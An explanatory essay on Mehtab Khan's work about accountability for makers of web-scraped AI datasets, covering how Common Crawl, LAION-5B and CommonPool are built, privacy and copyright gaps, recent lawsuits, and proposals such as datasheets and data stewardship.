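# Mehtab Khan on web-scraped training data and the accountability of dataset makers

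## How web-scraped datasets are made and whom they affect

Mehtab Khan is an assistant professor of law at Cleveland State University who writes about copyright, online platforms and artificial intelligence. Some of her work is about web-scraped datasets, which are collections of text, images or links that software gathers from websites and that developers use to train or test AI models. Khan argues that the people who assemble and release these datasets make decisions with legal consequences, but that the law leaves their duties towards the people in the data mostly undefined. She laid the groundwork for this argument in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, an article that she and the sociologist Alex Hanna posted as a draft in October 2022 for the 2023 volume of the Ohio State Technology Law Journal.

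Khan came to study datasets through her work on copyright. Her doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, finished in 2021, was about how internet platforms shape fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. She had already worked for Creative Commons and the Wikimedia Foundation, which both aim to make material freely available, and she held fellowships at Yale and Harvard before moving to Cleveland State in 2024. Her CV from that year lists an article on automated content moderation, as well as *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023), a paper with Harry Jiang, Timnit Gebru and others that calls for rules forcing companies to disclose their training data. It also lists drafts on fair use and generative AI, on legal protection for platforms that host AI output, and on what marginalised communities lose when others reuse open data. She took a newer draft, "Access to Datasets",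 to the online Law & Technology Workshop in January 2026. In it she argues that access to AI datasets is a public good comparable to open libraries. She therefore accepts large datasets as such but wants someone to be accountable for them.

### From web page to dataset

Many large datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of copied web pages that a small California nonprofit maintains. Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit in 2007 after leaving Google, which he feared would gain a monopoly on innovation through its store of data. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation interviewed the nonprofit's director and its main crawl engineer in 2023 for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). By then the archive had passed 9.5 petabytes. It had supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens (word fragments) in the training data of GPT-3, the model behind the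 first ChatGPT.

Common Crawl covers only part of the web. The engineer told Baack that the common description of it as a copy of the whole web is "absolutely not true". The crawler cannot visit everything, so Common Crawl ranks websites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how well connected they are. In its standard form, a domain's score is the sum of 1/d over all other domains, where d is the number of links on the shortest route from the other domain to this one. A direct link contributes 1, a route through one intermediate site contributes 1/2, and a domain with no route contributes nothing. Domains with high scores are more likely to enter a crawl, and more of their pages are included. The system also prioritizes addresses that are new or that it has not visited for a while. Each monthly crawl stops at around three billion pages. About half of those addresses have appeared in an earlier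 crawl, and most of the content is in English. Some sites, including the New York Times, keep the crawler out with robots.txt, a file that sets out what automated visitors may copy.

Common Crawl removes almost nothing except spam. Its director argues that researchers who want to measure hate speech need it in the archive, and that any cleaning should happen "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". This leaves the choice of what to remove to dataset makers, meaning whoever decides what goes into a dataset and how to filter, label and release it.

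Two popular text datasets, C4 from Google's parent company Alphabet and Pile-CC from the research group EleutherAI, are filtered versions of Common Crawl. Their filters were meant to raise quality, but they also determined whose writing a model would learn from, even though such choices can look purely technical. EleutherAI trained a classifier to keep pages that resembled ones Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. C4's makers dropped every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities, which also removed harmless material from LGBT communities.

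Image datasets need an extra step because Common Crawl rarely stores pictures. It stores each page's code, which contains the address of each picture and its alt-text, the short description that site owners add for readers who cannot see the image. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, describe how the team behind DataComp, a research project on training data, built its dataset CommonPool from this material. The team took Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, extracted the picture addresses and alt-text, and downloaded 16.8 billion images. Automatic filters discarded images and text that they classed as sexual or toxic, and a face-detection program marked where faces appeared. The team then removed duplicates, including images that also appear in the tests it planned to use for evaluating models. It released CommonPool in April 2023 with 12.8 billion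 image-text pairs, about three quarters of the number downloaded and still too many for anyone to check each one by hand.

The released CommonPool file is a table of image addresses, captions and technical details, without the images themselves. Anyone who wants the images runs a script that fetches each one again from its original website, so every user of CommonPool becomes a scraper too. LAION-5B, which the nonprofit LAION had released the year before, works the same way. It lists about 5.85 billion image links with captions, also from Common Crawl. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of it, although its makers had advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the models' behaviour and biases. LAION withdrew the list in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material through it, and published a version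 without the detected links in August 2024.

ImageNet, the older standard in image recognition, also took its pictures from the web, but people sorted them into categories by hand. It has more than 14 million images, according to Lilly Tech Systems' *Computer Vision Datasets*. CommonPool is about 900 times as large, and a person looking at one pair per second without stopping would need about 400 years to see it all. *On the State of Data in Computer Vision*, a survey on the website of the data-labelling company Scale, finds that new open datasets with labelled images have stayed roughly the same size since 2012. The growth came from using captions already on web pages instead of labels from annotators. Hand labelling did not guarantee care, though. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, cite an analysis by Crawford and Paglen that found offensive and derogatory labels on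 faces in ImageNet.

### Khan and Hanna's stages and subjects

Khan and Hanna focus on large-scale language datasets and large-scale computer vision datasets. Both were controversial by 2022, language datasets because publicly available writing was used to train text generators, and vision datasets because of facial recognition. Some datasets of both kinds are used only for training. Others are benchmarks, which researchers share to compare how well different models perform. A dataset that becomes a common reference point is hard to abandon even when its faults are known. Baack gives the example of BigScience, a research collaboration that set out to build a more open language model. It kept a filtered version of Common Crawl in its training data partly because leaving it out would have spoiled comparisons with earlier models.

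Making either kind of dataset involves what Khan and Hanna call "dozens of decisions" about what to collect, what to label, what to train on and how to make the result available. The article groups these decisions by stage. In Whitney and Norman's sequence, someone first defines the task the model will perform. Collection of suitable data follows, usually on a broad scale, which makes cleaning necessary. Annotators then add the labels that the model will learn to identify. Training, evaluation and deployment come after that.

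The sequence fits ImageNet better than CommonPool. CommonPool's makers had no single narrow task in mind. People had written its captions long before anyone thought of a dataset, so they had in effect done the labelling first, without knowing it. The stages remain useful as a checklist of decisions, but scraped datasets follow their order less strictly.

Whitney and Norman count five subjects, meaning the people and organisations involved. The curator is responsible for creating the dataset, and the annotator, often an outsourced worker, labels it. The data subject is the person whose image or details appear in it. The copyright holder may have exclusive rights over the material. The model subject is the person affected by the decisions of a model trained on the data. The last three roles can belong to three different people or to one, such as somebody who posts a self-portrait and later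 applies for a job through an automated screening system.

Khan and Hanna combine the two lists in a matrix of stages and subjects, which they use to identify basic legal issues at each stage. Their keywords are privacy and copyright. The matrix helps sort questions but doesn't show how often harm occurs. It is useful because anyone who alleges harm has to identify the stage at which it occurred and the person it affected, which a court or regulator would also need to know.

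Researchers had been writing about biased datasets for years, but Khan and Hanna justify their scheme by arguing that the development process had been treated as part of broader discussions of bias and discrimination, and that legal scholars in particular had paid it little attention. A finding of bias usually describes a finished product, such as a system that recognises some faces less reliably than others. The fault may lie in the task, the choice of sources or the labels, and a different person may be answerable in each case. Whitney and Norman describe one way a fault can arise during labelling, when the race or gender an annotator infers from a picture clashes with how the person in it identifies. Some harms also involve no bias. A patient whose medical photograph ends up in a training set has a complaint even if the resulting model treats everyone alike.

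Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, recommended Khan and Hanna's framework to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in a comment on AI accountability. King (2023) wrote that discussion of AI harms had dealt mostly with outputs and proportionately little with inputs, and she valued the framework as a way to assess whom informational harms affect at every stage of a dataset's creation. She also noted that people at large technology companies had developed most of the accountability mechanisms that Khan and Hanna review, because those companies had the most access to data.

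In their abstract, Khan and Hanna refer to facial recognition and text generation in general and name no individual dataset. Hong and colleagues applied Khan and Hanna's work to CommonPool, which appeared seven months after the date on the draft. Hong and colleagues needed more roles than the original five and ended up with eleven.

| Role | Who fills it for CommonPool | Where the role comes from |
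|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Anyone whom a picture or caption is about | Khan and Hanna |
| Copyright holder | Usually whoever made the picture | Khan and Hanna |
| Uploader | Whoever put the picture online | Hong and colleagues |
| Operator of the original website | Whoever runs the site and sets its terms | Hong and colleagues |
| Web archiver | Common Crawl | Hong and colleagues |
| Curator | The DataComp team | Khan and Hanna |
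| Annotator | The same team, using face-detection software | Khan and Hanna |
| Distributor | Hugging Face, the hosting site | Hong and colleagues |
| Dataset user | Anyone who downloads it, for instance to train a model | Hong and colleagues |
| Model user | Anyone who uses the resulting model | Hong and colleagues |
| Model subject | Anyone about whom the model makes a decision | Khan and Hanna |

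Most of the additions are intermediaries, which is an improvement for scraped data. Khan and Hanna treat distribution as one of the decisions that raise legal issues, but the list of five subjects has no separate place for the archive that supplies the pages or the site that distributes the finished table. Both organisations set policies that determine what everyone after them can do.

### One photograph, from blog to model

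Suppose that in 2016 an amateur photographer takes a picture of a friend at a charity run for cancer patients and posts it on a personal blog, with alt-text that gives the friend's full name and the event's name. The photographer is the copyright holder and the uploader, and the friend is the data subject. So far, only the photographer has made any decisions. Perhaps forty people see the picture, and the friend may not know it is online.

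Some months later Common Crawl's software copies the page. The ranking formula selects the blog without anyone there choosing it, and a blog with few incoming links might not be copied for years. The photographer could have blocked the crawler with robots.txt, but had little reason to think of it, since websites began using that file against AI scraping in large numbers only in 2023. The archived copy contains the friend's name and the picture's web address, but not the picture itself. The harm at this point is slight but lasting, because deleting the blog post does not delete the copy. The friend has begun to lose what legal scholars call "practical obscurity", the protection people have when information about them is public but scattered and hard to find.

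The dataset maker makes the next choices. A team like DataComp's takes the name and the picture's address from the old snapshot, downloads the picture and runs its filters. A toxicity filter has no reason to reject a smiling runner. The face detector will probably find the friend's face. In the DataComp team's comparison, the free program it chose found about 90.5 per cent of faces, against 93.75 per cent for Amazon's commercial system. If the program misses the face, the download script will not blur it. If it finds the face, the table records the exact position so that the script can blur it, but Hong and colleagues point out that this also lets any user extract faces from the dataset. In either case, the friend's name stays in the caption, next to the name of a cancer charity. The friend's privacy now depends on the team's choice of software, which the friend has never heard of, and the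 photographer has lost control over where the picture goes.

The team then releases the table through Hugging Face, which offers a tool for finding and removing one's own data, but the friend would first have to suspect that the data is there. If the photographer takes the picture off the blog, that prevents future downloads from that address but leaves earlier copies where they are. Adding a robots.txt rule for the whole blog has no effect, because the download software ignores site-wide rules, though it does follow tags on individual images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of how people refuse such uses, defines consent as permission that a user obtains by following the terms of the data's owner or host, and the friend is neither.

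A real dispute over LAION-5B suggests what would happen if the friend complained. Someone had found their own medical records through the dataset and wanted them removed. According to Hong and colleagues, one of LAION-5B's authors replied that the website holding the images was responsible, since the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images". It is true that the dataset file doesn't contain the images. Common Crawl's director says that sorting content is the job of those who use the archive. The friend would have to go back to the photographer, who is the only person in the chain able to take the picture down but has no power over the copies.

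A company that downloads the dataset decides what to train and whether to keep the blurring, which a single setting turns off. DataComp's team meant CommonPool for academic research, but the table's licence does not prohibit commercial use. A model can also retain some of its training data. Carlini and colleagues, whose work Hong and colleagues cite, recovered more than a thousand training images from several image generators. Prompting a model with a caption from its training data can produce a near copy of the image, and a caption containing the friend's name would be an obvious one to try. A thousand images is very few compared with the billions in these datasets, so the risk for any one photograph is probably small.

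The last person in the case doesn't have to appear in the photograph. If an employer screens job applicants with software that relies on the model, each applicant is a model subject, whether that applicant is the friend or a stranger whose picture was never scraped. The stranger could search every public dataset, find nothing, and still lose the job because of how a dataset maker chose and filtered pictures of other people.

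## Where privacy and copyright law leave gaps

Neither the friend in that photograph nor the rejected applicant has an obvious claim against the team that built the dataset. Privacy law might help the friend, depending on where the friend lives and who the team are. Copyright law might help the photographer. Neither law helps the applicant much, because the applicant was never in the data. Khan claims that the law leaves the duties of dataset makers and hosting sites unclear. An audit and several lawsuits have since tested that claim, and they support more of it on privacy than on copyright.

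### What "publicly available" means

In *Contextualizing ‘Open Data’ and AI*, an essay that the AI Now Institute published in July 2021, Khan argues that the meaning of "publicly available information" depends on context and jurisdiction, and that policymakers and dataset makers keep renegotiating it. Khan objects to dataset makers using the phrase for what they scrape as though it settled whether they may scrape it. California and Oregon, for example, exempt publicly available information from their privacy statutes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such exemption, so a photo on a personal blog is still personal data there even though anyone can look at it.

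Khan's second point is that legal recourse exists only for people with "a corresponding national legal framework" and the resources to use it. Clearview AI scraped photos from social media to build a face-recognition system, and Khan notes that it sold its tools to state agencies in the United Arab Emirates, where the law discriminates against LGBTQ people. Someone living there could be in Clearview's data and also be sought by one of those agencies. The American lawsuits against the company centered on the First Amendment, and Khan doubted that they would give a remedy to anyone abroad. Her doubt was reasonable, since Clearview's 2022 settlement of an Illinois case included an agreement to stop selling its face database to most private buyers in the United States, which doesn't help a person whom a foreign government is watching.

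### What the CommonPool audit found

Khan's essay includes no measurements of how much personal data these datasets contain, but Hong and colleagues made some for CommonPool. In April 2025 they downloaded the official small version, a random selection of 12.8 million image-text pairs, or 0.1 per cent of the whole. More than a fifth of the links no longer worked. They ran text recognition on the images and flagged likely personal data with keyword searches and a Microsoft detection tool. The tool raised many false alarms by mistaking random strings of digits for account numbers, so they checked the flagged items by eye and counted only those they could confirm.

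| What they looked for | Number in the sample | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés and cover letters of people with a traceable online presence | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images of human faces in which the blurring software had detected no face | 854 out of 100,000 images | 100 to 119 million |
| Images from websites in children's privacy certification programmes | 315 | 272,000 to 358,000 |
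| Items linking a full name to religion, race or sexual orientation | 142 | None given |

Hong and colleagues were strict about what they counted as a résumé. A search found 3,634 downloadable candidates, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They kept only those that matched a LinkedIn profile or similar page on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Some résumés gave a home address, a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Elsewhere in the sample they found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

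These figures are mostly lower bounds, because the searches were in English and missed anything the keywords didn't catch. The face figure is less serious than it sounds, because most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. Some people had probably put their résumés online for employers to see. The audit measured what is in the dataset, not what any model has leaked. One case shows why asking people to take down their own data is a poor safeguard. A military document with a US social security number had appeared on a social media account in the document owner's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different image site, so deleting the original post would not have affected it.

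Which laws apply depends on who holds the data. California's privacy act covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in yearly revenue. Hong and colleagues therefore think it probably did not apply to an academic or nonprofit team compiling CommonPool. Oregon's act took effect in July 2024, more than a year after CommonPool's release, and did not cover nonprofits until 2025. A large technology company that trains on CommonPool would probably fall under both acts. This is close to the gap Khan described, because the statutes cover companies that use the dataset but not the people who chose its contents.

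European law is stricter, at least on paper. The GDPR applies to organizations of any size, and it could bind an American team if a regulator treated scraping as monitoring people in the EU, as regulators did with Clearview. A company training on CommonPool would need a legal basis for using each person's data. It would also need a special ground, such as explicit consent, to use health details or to use faces for identification. Hong and colleagues still call enforcement against the dataset's compilers "murky", because a research team could invoke exemptions for research or free expression.

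Hong and colleagues' boldest claim is that scraped data like CommonPool is not "publicly available" in the legal sense. Under the California and Oregon statutes, a business that relies on a person having made information public needs a reasonable basis for believing that they did. On their view, an automated scraper never has such a basis, because it cannot tell a deliberate publication from a leak or from a post meant for a small group. This argument is convincing for a passport scan on an image-hosting site. It is weaker for a news photograph, because both statutes also exempt widely distributed media, and Hong and colleagues concede that much of CommonPool could arguably qualify. They also ask state legislatures to write an express exclusion for indiscriminate scraping, which would be unnecessary if the statutes already clearly excluded it.

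New statutes don't necessarily close the gap between countries either. India and the United States were the most common countries on the résumés in the audit. India passed a data protection act in 2023, two years after Khan's essay, but the act exempts personal data that people made public themselves. An Indian job seeker who posted a résumé in 2016 may therefore still have no claim.

### Who copied, and at which stage

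Copyright owners have found it easier to take dataset makers to court. In her draft on fair use and generative AI, Khan argues that courts should modify the fair use analysis for these cases. US judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Khan would have them also weigh the decisions made during a system's development, to identify "what is infringing conduct and who should be responsible". Her reasons are that the extent of AI platforms' liability is unclear and that nobody can predict how much of a model's output will infringe.

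Her proposal combines the questions of who is responsible for copying and whether the copying is fair use, which courts usually treat separately. Fair use is a defence that a judge normally considers after working out who copied what. The rules on direct infringement (doing the copying) and contributory infringement (helping someone else to do it) already deal with responsibility. But Khan is right that the stage matters, as a lawsuit against Stanford University shows.

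EVOX Productions photographs nearly every car model sold in the United States and licenses the pictures to dealers and car websites. It sued Stanford and three other universities on 31 December 2024. EVOX Productions' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) concerns 11,364 car pictures that Stanford allegedly offered for download from ImageNet's server, and another 225 on a different Stanford page under the name "Stanford Cars Dataset". This is narrower than the suit over ImageNet described in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stanford University sued for copyright infringement* (2026). EVOX alleges that other websites copied the 225 pictures from Stanford, and that Sighthound, which sells licence-plate recognition software, trained on the Stanford data.

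In the court's first ruling, in July 2025, the judge let the direct infringement claim against Stanford proceed and dismissed the contributory claim, but allowed EVOX to try again, according to BYU Copyright Blog's *The Race Isn't Over*. She also dismissed Rice University and Baylor College of Medicine because EVOX had not shown that they aimed their conduct at California. The University of Michigan is also out of the case. Khan's point about jurisdiction therefore applies even within one country, since a dataset maker in Texas fell outside a California court's reach for what was allegedly the same project.

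EVOX rewrote its contributory claim, and the case survived a second motion to dismiss. Stanford answered in March 2026 with a fair use defence. No judge has ruled on it yet, but the court could do so without a trial at the summary judgment stage, which begins in December 2026.

Edward Lee, a law professor who writes the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, thinks Stanford should win. The fair use statute lists research and scholarship among its examples, and in *Was ImageNet offered illegally?* he argues that it is hard to see any other purpose for ImageNet. Researchers used it in an annual competition that produced some of the most cited work in the field. Lee's *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* traces the practice of training on very large datasets back to universities, where researchers discovered that more data made models better. He warns that a loss for Stanford would bring more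 suits against universities. Lee accepts that a court would still have to consider all four fair use factors.

The difficulty for Lee is that EVOX objects to Stanford putting the pictures where anyone could download them. EVOX says its claim doesn't focus on creating a dataset, training a model or publishing papers, though it doesn't concede that these are fair use. The judge accordingly found Stanford's fair use arguments inapplicable at that point in the case. Lee replies that making the data available was part of the research. He has a good point, since other scientists can't check a result without the data behind it. EVOX answers that a password would have kept the public out. The outcome may depend on whether the research required open release or whether it was merely convenient. That question concerns one decision at one stage, much as Khan recommends.

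### Datasets made of links

Stanford allegedly had the pictures on its own server. With LAION-5B and CommonPool, the user makes the lasting copy, so a copyright owner would probably have to argue that the dataset maker contributed to the user's infringement. That has become harder since the Supreme Court's ruling in Cox, a case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes one remaining argument, that a service is tailored to infringement. A court has let authors pursue this argument against the chipmaker Nvidia over scripts it supplied in connection with The Pile, a text dataset. The court accepted for now that the scripts might have no lawful use. The same argument would be hard to make about CommonPool's download script, which fetches billions of images of every kind, many of which anyone may copy.

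EVOX Productions has also sued over LAION-5B. Its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), filed in July, alleges that the dataset links to over 100,000 of the company's photographs. The defendants are Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt, but not LAION itself, which is based in Hamburg. EVOX alleges that Stability AI paid for much of the work and that LAION thanked Stability and Hugging Face as sponsors. If that is true, the company that wanted the dataset was not the organisation that made it, and a matrix that includes the curator but not the funder would omit an important party.

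Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION in its home country after LAION's software downloaded one of his pictures to check it against its caption. He lost in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION* (2025). The appeal court's main reason, according to its press release (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*), was that German law lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis. The judges held that compiling the dataset was already applied research because it was a methodical step towards later knowledge. It made no difference that commercial firms could also use the dataset, because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

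CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that the judges also relied on the general exception for text and data mining, which is open to businesses. Owners can opt out of that exception. The site hosting Kneschke's picture had banned automated downloading in its written terms, but the court did not accept this as the machine-readable notice the law required.

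The ruling is not final. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the case on 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026), and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for its decision. The finding about influence deserves the court's attention. EVOX's allegations about Stability's money are unproven, and funding a project is not the same as controlling it, but the allegations concern the relationship on which LAION's research exemption depends.

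For now, German law is clearer than US law about the dataset maker's position, and it permits the work. So the law does cover dataset makers, but the German exemption still fits Khan's worry about responsibility, because it protects the research organisation while companies train commercial products on the dataset it made.

### How the copies were obtained

Two rulings from June 2025 dealt with AI companies that had gathered their own training books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was buying printed copies and scanning them, but that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria found fair use after considering Meta's downloads from pirate sites together with the training they were meant for, rather than separately. He stressed that the thirteen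 authors who sued had brought too little evidence of harm to their market, so other authors might do better. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

The two judges disagreed about whether a decision made early in development can infringe copyright even if the finished use is lawful, which is the question Khan's draft raises. Alsup's approach is closer to hers. In the case before him, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed his distinction, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

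Later cases have not settled the question. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that authors may pursue Nvidia for direct infringement over books from pirate libraries. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), let two adult-film companies continue a suit against Meta over films it allegedly downloaded through BitTorrent for training. Both rulings establish only that the claims are plausible enough to continue.

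European law may draw a line similar to Alsup's. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he considers training on protected works generally lawful under the mining exception if the developer has lawful access and avoids obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

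The legal status of most web-scraped data falls between that of a purchased book and a pirated one. The photographer's blog, for example, was open to everyone. Bartz and Kadrey do not settle whether copying from an open page against the owner's stated wishes counts as lawful acquisition. This question matters more to the makers of scraped datasets than the rule on piracy does.

### Harms that fit neither body of law

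Some complaints would fail even if the claimants won all of these cases. In her draft on open data, Khan writes that many harms to marginalised groups "are not directly mapped onto existing IP and privacy law frameworks". She is mainly concerned with indigenous communities and groups in the Global South, who lose control over their knowledge and its meaning once others make it openly available. Suppose a dataset includes photographs of a traditional textile pattern. The pattern may be centuries old with no single author, so nobody holds a copyright in it. It also isn't personal data, because it identifies no individual, so the community can't bring Kneschke's claim or the friend's. Khan notes that such groups speak of "data sovereignty" instead, and she proposes analysing harms to groups as well as individuals. She is surely right that the gap exists, though it is much older than AI datasets,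 and a remedy would require deciding who speaks for the community.

Jerrold Soh, a law scholar in Singapore, is more hopeful about existing law. He argues that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can already impose duties on dataset providers. This is a serious objection to Khan, because courts have often extended negligence to new activities without waiting for a statute. A provider that learns its dataset links to someone's medical records and leaves the link in place looks careless in the ordinary sense. It is harder to prove that the carelessness caused the damage. The rejected job applicant would have to trace a decision by an employer's software back through a model and its developer to how a dataset maker filtered pictures years earlier, probably without access to the records of the employer, the developer or the dataset maker.

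Dataset makers are subject to the law, but courts are still working out the rules, and owners of valuable works are best placed to enforce them. EVOX says it has invested more than $54 million in its photo library, and it owns copyrights in over a million images. It discovered its pictures in Stanford's dataset in September 2020 and, six years later, is still waiting for a judge to decide whether Stanford could lawfully put them online. Few people who find their own face or résumé in a dataset could afford such a long lawsuit.

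## Documentation and outside oversight of dataset makers

Lawsuits usually start after a dataset is in circulation, but Khan wants duties that apply earlier, while its makers are still deciding what goes into it. In the AI Now essay, she calls for clearer legal obligations for dataset makers and hosting sites, covering how they develop and distribute datasets. She also wants engineers to explain why they created their categories and labels. The essay doesn't specify what the obligations should be, who would enforce them or what the penalty for a breach would be.

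The essay also discusses two remedies that are less clearly Khan's own proposals. She notes that other scholars have recommended mandatory datasheets, documents that answer set questions about a dataset. She brings up third-party audits mainly to ask whether an audit in the United States would carry the same weight as one in a country of the Global South.

*AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (Jiang, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which Khan co-wrote with eight others, including Hanna and Gebru, makes the most direct call for legislation by demanding compulsory disclosure of training data. It also recommends tools that help artists keep their work out of the data. Khan and Hanna's article on stages and subjects is partly a survey. King describes it as an overview of mechanisms that were then emerging, so including a mechanism there doesn't show that Khan wants to make it law.

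### Datasheets

Electronic components come with a sheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed a similar sheet for every dataset, made up of answers to a set of questions. The dataset's makers would read all the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans, and then answer each group when they reached the stage it covers.

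| Group | Examples of what the makers must explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, for whom, and who paid |
| Composition | Whether anyone could identify individuals from the data |
| Collection process | Whether the people concerned knew, consented and can withdraw consent |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Whether the makers kept the raw data |
| Uses | Tasks for which nobody should use the dataset |
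| Distribution | Restrictions that third parties have placed on the material |
| Maintenance | Who looks after the dataset and how to contact them |

The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues also oppose automating the process, because they want makers to reflect on what they are doing. Some of the questions suit scraped datasets well. Answering the one about funding would reveal the kind of relationship that EVOX alleges between Stability AI and LAION. Another asks whether a dataset depends on outside links and whether anyone guarantees that they will last. This matters for CommonPool because some of its links no longer work.

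The weakness of datasheets is that a dataset maker can answer every question honestly and change nothing. CommonPool's makers could complete the part on notification and consent by writing that they notified nobody and asked nobody for consent. The answers may also be wrong, since the makers of such a large dataset can't look through all of it. Gebru and colleagues themselves say that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains.

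Khan cites "Datasheets for Datasets" for the idea of "mandating" datasheets, but the paper proposes a professional practice that makers may adapt to their own work. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Product teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with factual ones. This was sensible for a voluntary form, since few companies would publish an admission that they had broken the rules, but it left others to judge whether a dataset complied. If datasheets became compulsory, the law would have to specify who must complete them, let a regulator compare the answers with the data, and set a penalty for false or missing answers.

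### A document for each stage

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, ask for considerably more. They were a team at Google that included Hanna, and they borrowed their method from software engineering, where each stage of a project produces its own paperwork. Their version has five documents, each with an owner who is responsible for it:

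1. A requirements specification explains why anyone needs the data, who will use it and whom it will affect. Its owner consults people with conflicting needs and records how the team resolved the conflicts.
2. A design document sets out how the team will meet those requirements, which alternatives it considered and why no existing dataset would do.
3. An implementation diary records why the team made particular choices during collection and labelling, much as programmers leave comments in code.
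4. A testing report compares the finished dataset with its requirements. It also covers adversarial testing, in which someone deliberately looks for ways the data could cause harm, such as by leaking private information.
5. A maintenance plan covers how the team will find and correct errors. It involves a funder as well as a "data contester", a person who challenges what the dataset contains.

Hutchinson and colleagues advise treating a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent". For CommonPool, the testing report would probably have helped most. Hong and colleagues found passports and credit cards by checking only a small sample, and a tester could have done the same before the release. The requirements specification would have helped less, because a team that wants data for general use has little reason to exclude anything.

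The framework also leaves out enforcement. Hutchinson and colleagues describe accountability as a process in which the responsible people give information to a forum, which discusses it and imposes consequences. They concentrate on the information and put liability outside their scope. In the internal audits they describe, reviewers judge the documents against the organisation's own policies, so a company with lax policies could pass. Under a legal duty, a regulator or court would act as the forum. It could require the owner to hand over the testing report, apply a standard the company had not written, and stop a release or impose a fine. Khan's call for clearer obligations would need to be this specific before a dataset maker could follow it.

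Hutchinson and colleagues accept that nobody can delete every copy of a dataset once its makers have shared it, so they recommend tightly controlling sharing when people may need to challenge the contents.

### The Data Stewardship Organization

Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) designed a system around that kind of control in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*. Their proposal came out of BigScience, the collaboration that kept Common Crawl in its training data and had more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries. The system is a form of data stewardship, in which a named body has continuing responsibility for a dataset and answers to the people the data concerns.

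The proposal has six kinds of participant. Rights-holders are people or organisations with privacy or property rights in the data. Providers, such as publishers and archives, bring data into the system. Hosts store it and control access, and modelers apply to the hosts for data to train on. Helpers are lawyers and advocacy groups who advise on the rights of everyone affected. The sixth is the Data Stewardship Organization itself, where representatives of the other five meet and agree on common rules.

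Most of the binding force comes from contracts. A provider and a host sign an agreement that may limit the data to research. The host must then include the same limit in its agreement with each modeler, along with a ban on passing the data on. Jernite and colleagues call this "flow-down". They designed the system for text but think much of it would suit other data about people, so it could apply to the photograph of the charity runner. If the friend found the caption and objected, the host would have to remove it. Modelers might also have to replace their copies after a set period, which would remove the caption from those too. Removal would not affect models already trained on it. The friend would still be much better off than the person who found their medical records through LAION-5B and was told to go to the original website.

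The design also responds to Khan's worry about people outside the US and Europe. Jernite and colleagues want hosts in many countries, so that a person requesting removal and the host can rely on the same law and understand each other. Providers may use their own licences, and the paper gives a Māori data sovereignty licence as an example. Such a licence would probably help an indigenous community more than an audit in California would.

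The Data Stewardship Organization has little power of its own, however. It drafts standard licences, classifies other people's licences, and can supply a procedure for deciding which removal requests are legitimate, but it isn't a party to any of the contracts. If a host ignored the friend, the organisation could not fine the host, and the friend might have no right to enforce a contract that only others had signed. A company that scraped the web without joining would owe nothing under the scheme. Legislation could bind every host whether or not it had joined, let an inspector check that hosts had deleted the data, and give the friend a claim against a host that refused.

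### What dataset makers did voluntarily

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a track for papers that introduce datasets. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, examined 238 of these papers: all those from 2021 and 2022, and 80 of the 193 from 2023. A datasheet accompanied 48 per cent of the papers in 2021, 62 per cent in 2022 and 53 per cent in 2023. The true shares may be higher, because some makers may have posted datasheets elsewhere. Datasheets were common by 2023, but about half of that year's papers still came without one, five years after Gebru and colleagues circulated their first draft.

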